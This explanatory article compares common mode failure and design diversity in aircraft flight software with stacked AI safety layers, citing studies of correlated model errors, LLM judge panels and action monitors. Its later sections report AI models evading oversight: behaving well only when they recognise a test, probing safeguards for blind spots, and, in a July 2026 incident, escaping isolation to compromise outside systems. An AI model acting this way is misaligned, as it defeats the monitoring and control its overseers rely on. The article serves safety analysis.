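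In 1985, Anderson and colleagues tried a different form of diversity, recovery blocks, in an experiment with professional programmers. A system with recovery blocks runs one version of a piece of code, checks the result and, if the check fails, goes back and runs an alternative. In a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, this dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures (74%), but it made the software larger and slower.

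### Diversity in the A320 and the Boeing 777

On an earlier project, the 7J7, Boeing planned to have several teams write flight control software independently from the same requirements. The teams had to ask so many questions about what the requirements meant that Boeing considered their independence irreparably lost. Each clarification could give them all the same interpretation, including any mistake in it. Refusing to answer would have kept the teams independent but left each to guess what unclear requirements meant.

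The 777, which grew out of that work, takes most of its diversity from hardware. The A320 has more variety in its software.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Two types, ELAC and SEC | Three identical primary flight computers |
| Inside each computer | A control lane and a monitor lane | Three lanes with different processors |
| Software | Four different packages, one for each lane of each type | Written by different teams in one language, Ada, and translated by different compilers |
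| Handling disagreement | A computer drops out if its lanes differ by too much for too long | The system selects the middle value, and the lanes monitor each other |

The 777's arrangement protects against a design error in one processor or compiler, but a mistake in the requirements could still affect all nine lanes. The A320's four packages offer more protection against coding errors. One working computer is enough to control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety requirements, and the fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one out of service. The A320 also has a mechanical backup for pitch and yaw, which Airbus did not count towards its safety targets.

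Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two designs that engineers cannot rely on design diversity to protect against common mode failures in software. They are right if relying on diversity means multiplying the programs' failure rates as if they failed independently, or writing any one program less carefully. Airbus did neither; it developed each package to the strictest software standard of the time and treated the differences as an extra precaution. Diversity is also an extra precaution under DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, because engineers usually cannot measure how different two programs are.

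None of this is a reason to leave diversity out. The double ELAC loss is direct evidence that it can work, although the flaw was in a component and not in the code. The SECs could take over because they were different computers. On CI202, the crew had a backup that differed even more, a manual brake that did not need the three failed computers. Both cases fit the regulators' preference for a backup that works differently from the main system over a second program written to the same requirements.

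## Do the safety layers around AI models share flaws?

AI developers also rely on redundancy, protecting a model with separate safety layers such as safety training, input or output filters, monitors and human review. They call this approach defence in depth, a term adopted from safety engineering. OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes it as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy".

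The argument for stacking safety layers relies on the same multiplication that engineers perform at an AND gate. People seldom do this calculation for AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the two extremes for ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If 5% of failures are shared, as in the earlier three-channel example, all ten fail together about 1 time in 200.

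### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor labels the examples from which a stronger model learns.
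- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty, and alter it.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined work.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

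They then judged which techniques could fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
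| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

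Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are among the cheapest techniques to add to current models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all three depend on someone or something being able to judge its work. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less redundancy than three independent safeguards would provide.

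Six of the seven techniques are exposed to dangerous generalization, in which a model behaves well in situations like those in training but not elsewhere. The exception, Scientist AI, would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little incentive to build it. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have mostly different weaknesses. According to the table, though, both are still exposed to dangerous generalization.

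The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call exploratory, and the text and table disagree in places. The table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. The text also describes dangerous generalization as a key weakness of representation engineering, but later as a weakness of debate that representation engineering does not share. The text lists capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as "unclear".

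Two techniques in the same row may also fail at different times, since the rating means only that each has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The analysis excludes monitoring and other protections around a finished model. A filter might still stop an action that all seven techniques had failed to prevent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers often use one model to check another, which helps most when the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the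 time.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The researchers counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their figures show whether models fail in the same way, not how often they fail together.

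In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

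In a separate test, strong models gained less from a weak supervisor's labels when the two models were more alike. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. To establish the cause, they would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

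A panel of judges runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

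n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges might be less divided over a clearly harmful action. But the pattern appears in more than one panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

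AI-written code shows a similar weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs generated by coding agents. They found substantial common mode failure, even though the programs came from 23 models and were written in three programming languages.

### Another judge or another kind of check?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured five layers much closer to those in real use. Each layer checks the actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Four were AI judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

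Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

In the beta-factor model, the two judges have a shared fraction of about 46%, compared with roughly 2 to 4% for pairs of components in nuclear plants. The comparison is loose because Yang's test cases are not a sample of everyday operation. Some actions are also harder to recognize than others, which leads separately built checks to miss the same ones, as in the 27-program experiment. Yang attributes 32 to 62% of the overlap between the judges to this difficulty, depending on the method.

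Making one layer more accurate did not necessarily improve the whole system. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but it caught none of the cases that every panel of three judges had missed.

These results support the aviation authorities' preference for a backup that works differently, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The rule layer's developers had tuned it on some of the test cases. On an outside set, it missed 52.9% of harmful actions, and its failures overlapped more with the judges'. The pair's 1.3% figure also comes from only seven joint misses, and Yang did not test the layers against an opponent who adapts to the checks.

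### A worked example

In a hypothetical system, an AI agent handles a company's files, and harm occurs only if the agent attempts a harmful action and a filter, an AI monitor and a human reviewer all miss it. Suppose the agent attempts such an action in 1 task out of 1,000, and each check misses it 10% of the time. If these four events are independent, their probabilities multiply under an AND gate, and the chance of harm is 1 in a million per task.

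An engineer doing a CMA would turn each of the six pairs of events into an independence principle and ask what the two events have in common.

| Possible shared element | How one flaw could affect several layers | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent, filter and monitor all treat the same harmful action as normal | Fixed limits on what the agent can access |
| Training data | The filter and monitor have never seen an example of a certain harm | Examples collected by separate teams |
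| Written policy | The policy omits a harm, so neither the AI checks nor the reviewer look for it | A review that starts from possible harms instead of the policy |
| Test set | Developers tune the filter and monitor on the same cases and leave the same gaps | Separate tests that neither team has seen |
| Infrastructure | One logging fault hides an action from both the monitor and the reviewer | Blocking actions when the records are incomplete |
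| Deadline pressure | Staff loosen the filter, and the reviewer approves cases too quickly | Authority to delay a release |

Safety layers can also fail together when one depends on another. Human reviewers who see only the cases a monitor selects cannot catch what it misses. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check its own coding agents. The monitor reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people.

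If the invented system works this way, and only the reviewer can stop an action that passes the filter, a harmful action that passes the filter gets through when the monitor misses it or the reviewer wrongly clears it. The chance of harm getting through rises from 1 in a million to 19 in a million. If the filter and monitor also share half their misses, about the same proportion as Yang's two judges, the chance reaches 55 in a million. A harm missing from the written policy could get past every layer even if none of them malfunctioned.

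The numbers in such a calculation may also share a flaw. Developers test a model to estimate how often it misbehaves, and they measure a monitor's miss rate partly on the misbehaviour those tests produce. If a model can tell a test from real use, it might behave well in a refusal test, a simulated office and an exercise with hired attackers because it recognises each one as a test. Three good results would then be little more reassuring than one, and the monitor's measured miss rate might not apply to misbehaviour that the tests failed to bring out.

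Several evaluations designed for short tasks can all miss a problem that appears only in long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the behavior it had seen.

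### How well does the aviation method fit?

The biggest difference from mechanical systems is that a capable model may look for weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI warns that a long-running model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If all the layers together miss 1 attempt in 1,000, a model that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts also give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm, but this helps only if someone acts on it in time.

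A search for weaknesses can lead to a shared one, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models moved beyond the intended boundaries "despite existing controls". According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the same internal service let agents that should have been separate exchange messages and connected them to the internet. The agents' separation from each other and from the internet had therefore depended on the same infrastructure. A CMA question about shared resources might have exposed that dependence, but an engineer thinking only of accidental failures might have judged it harmless. ARP4761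 leaves deliberate attacks to other methods, so a version for AI would need to cover such attacks.

Safety layers also change more often than certified aircraft equipment. In 50 of 112 batches for one of the judges in Yang's study, the provider supplied a different model version from the one requested. An analysis of independence can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, so developers would have to record which versions they examined and repeat the analysis when one changes.

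There is also no agreed measure of independence. Kim and colleagues count matching wrong answers, Goel and colleagues adjust agreement for chance, and Kohli estimates effective votes. Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate, about 1.3 for the two judges above. These methods measure different things, and each result applies only to the cases tested.

But CMA does not depend on such a measure. Engineers developed it to look for errors whose probability they cannot estimate, and many weaknesses in AI models are of this kind. A developer can check whether its filter and monitor share a base model without estimating how often they will fail together. Error tolerance also applies to AI models, since restrictions on an agent's access can limit the damage from a mistake that nobody found in training.

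Developers would need to measure shared errors as well as use the questionnaire to ask about shared origins, because models can make the same mistakes without any known connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An engineer checking only suppliers and specifications might have called these models independent.

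When agents copy a bad habit from one another, such as cheating, the result is closer to a cascade than to a common mode failure. Keeping the agents apart could stop the spread, but it would not help if training had given every agent the same tendency to cheat. The two problems can also combine when a shared tendency makes agents quicker to copy one another.

### Do developers check for shared flaws?

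OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes defence in depth from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 lists the four layers as alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on alignment and blocking safeguards.

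OpenAI's safeguards show some attention to independence. On 20 September, one layer failed and a research agent gained limited internet access. Monitoring, a different kind of layer, detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two mutually independent layers.

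OpenAI also has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. For frontier models, output also stops if the central system becomes unavailable. OpenAI continually tests the isolation with teams of its strongest models. Similarity helps here because a test model that resembles the contained one may find the same weaknesses the contained model would.

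OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several stages of monitoring: activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. The probes use different evidence from a model that reads the agent's actions, so the two may have different blind spots, but OpenAI would have to measure whether they do.

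None of this is a systematic check. The account in 日本時事新聞 mentions no list of independence assumptions and no search across all the layers for shared flaws. Such a check would fit naturally in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

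No AI safety work seems to cite CMA or ARP4761 by name, although the literature is large and growing fast, so one may exist. Dung and Mai's table of techniques and conditions comes close to the method, but they start from the Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when holes in several protective layers line up. Yang compares the new measure with the beta factor, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* draws on Knight and Leveson.
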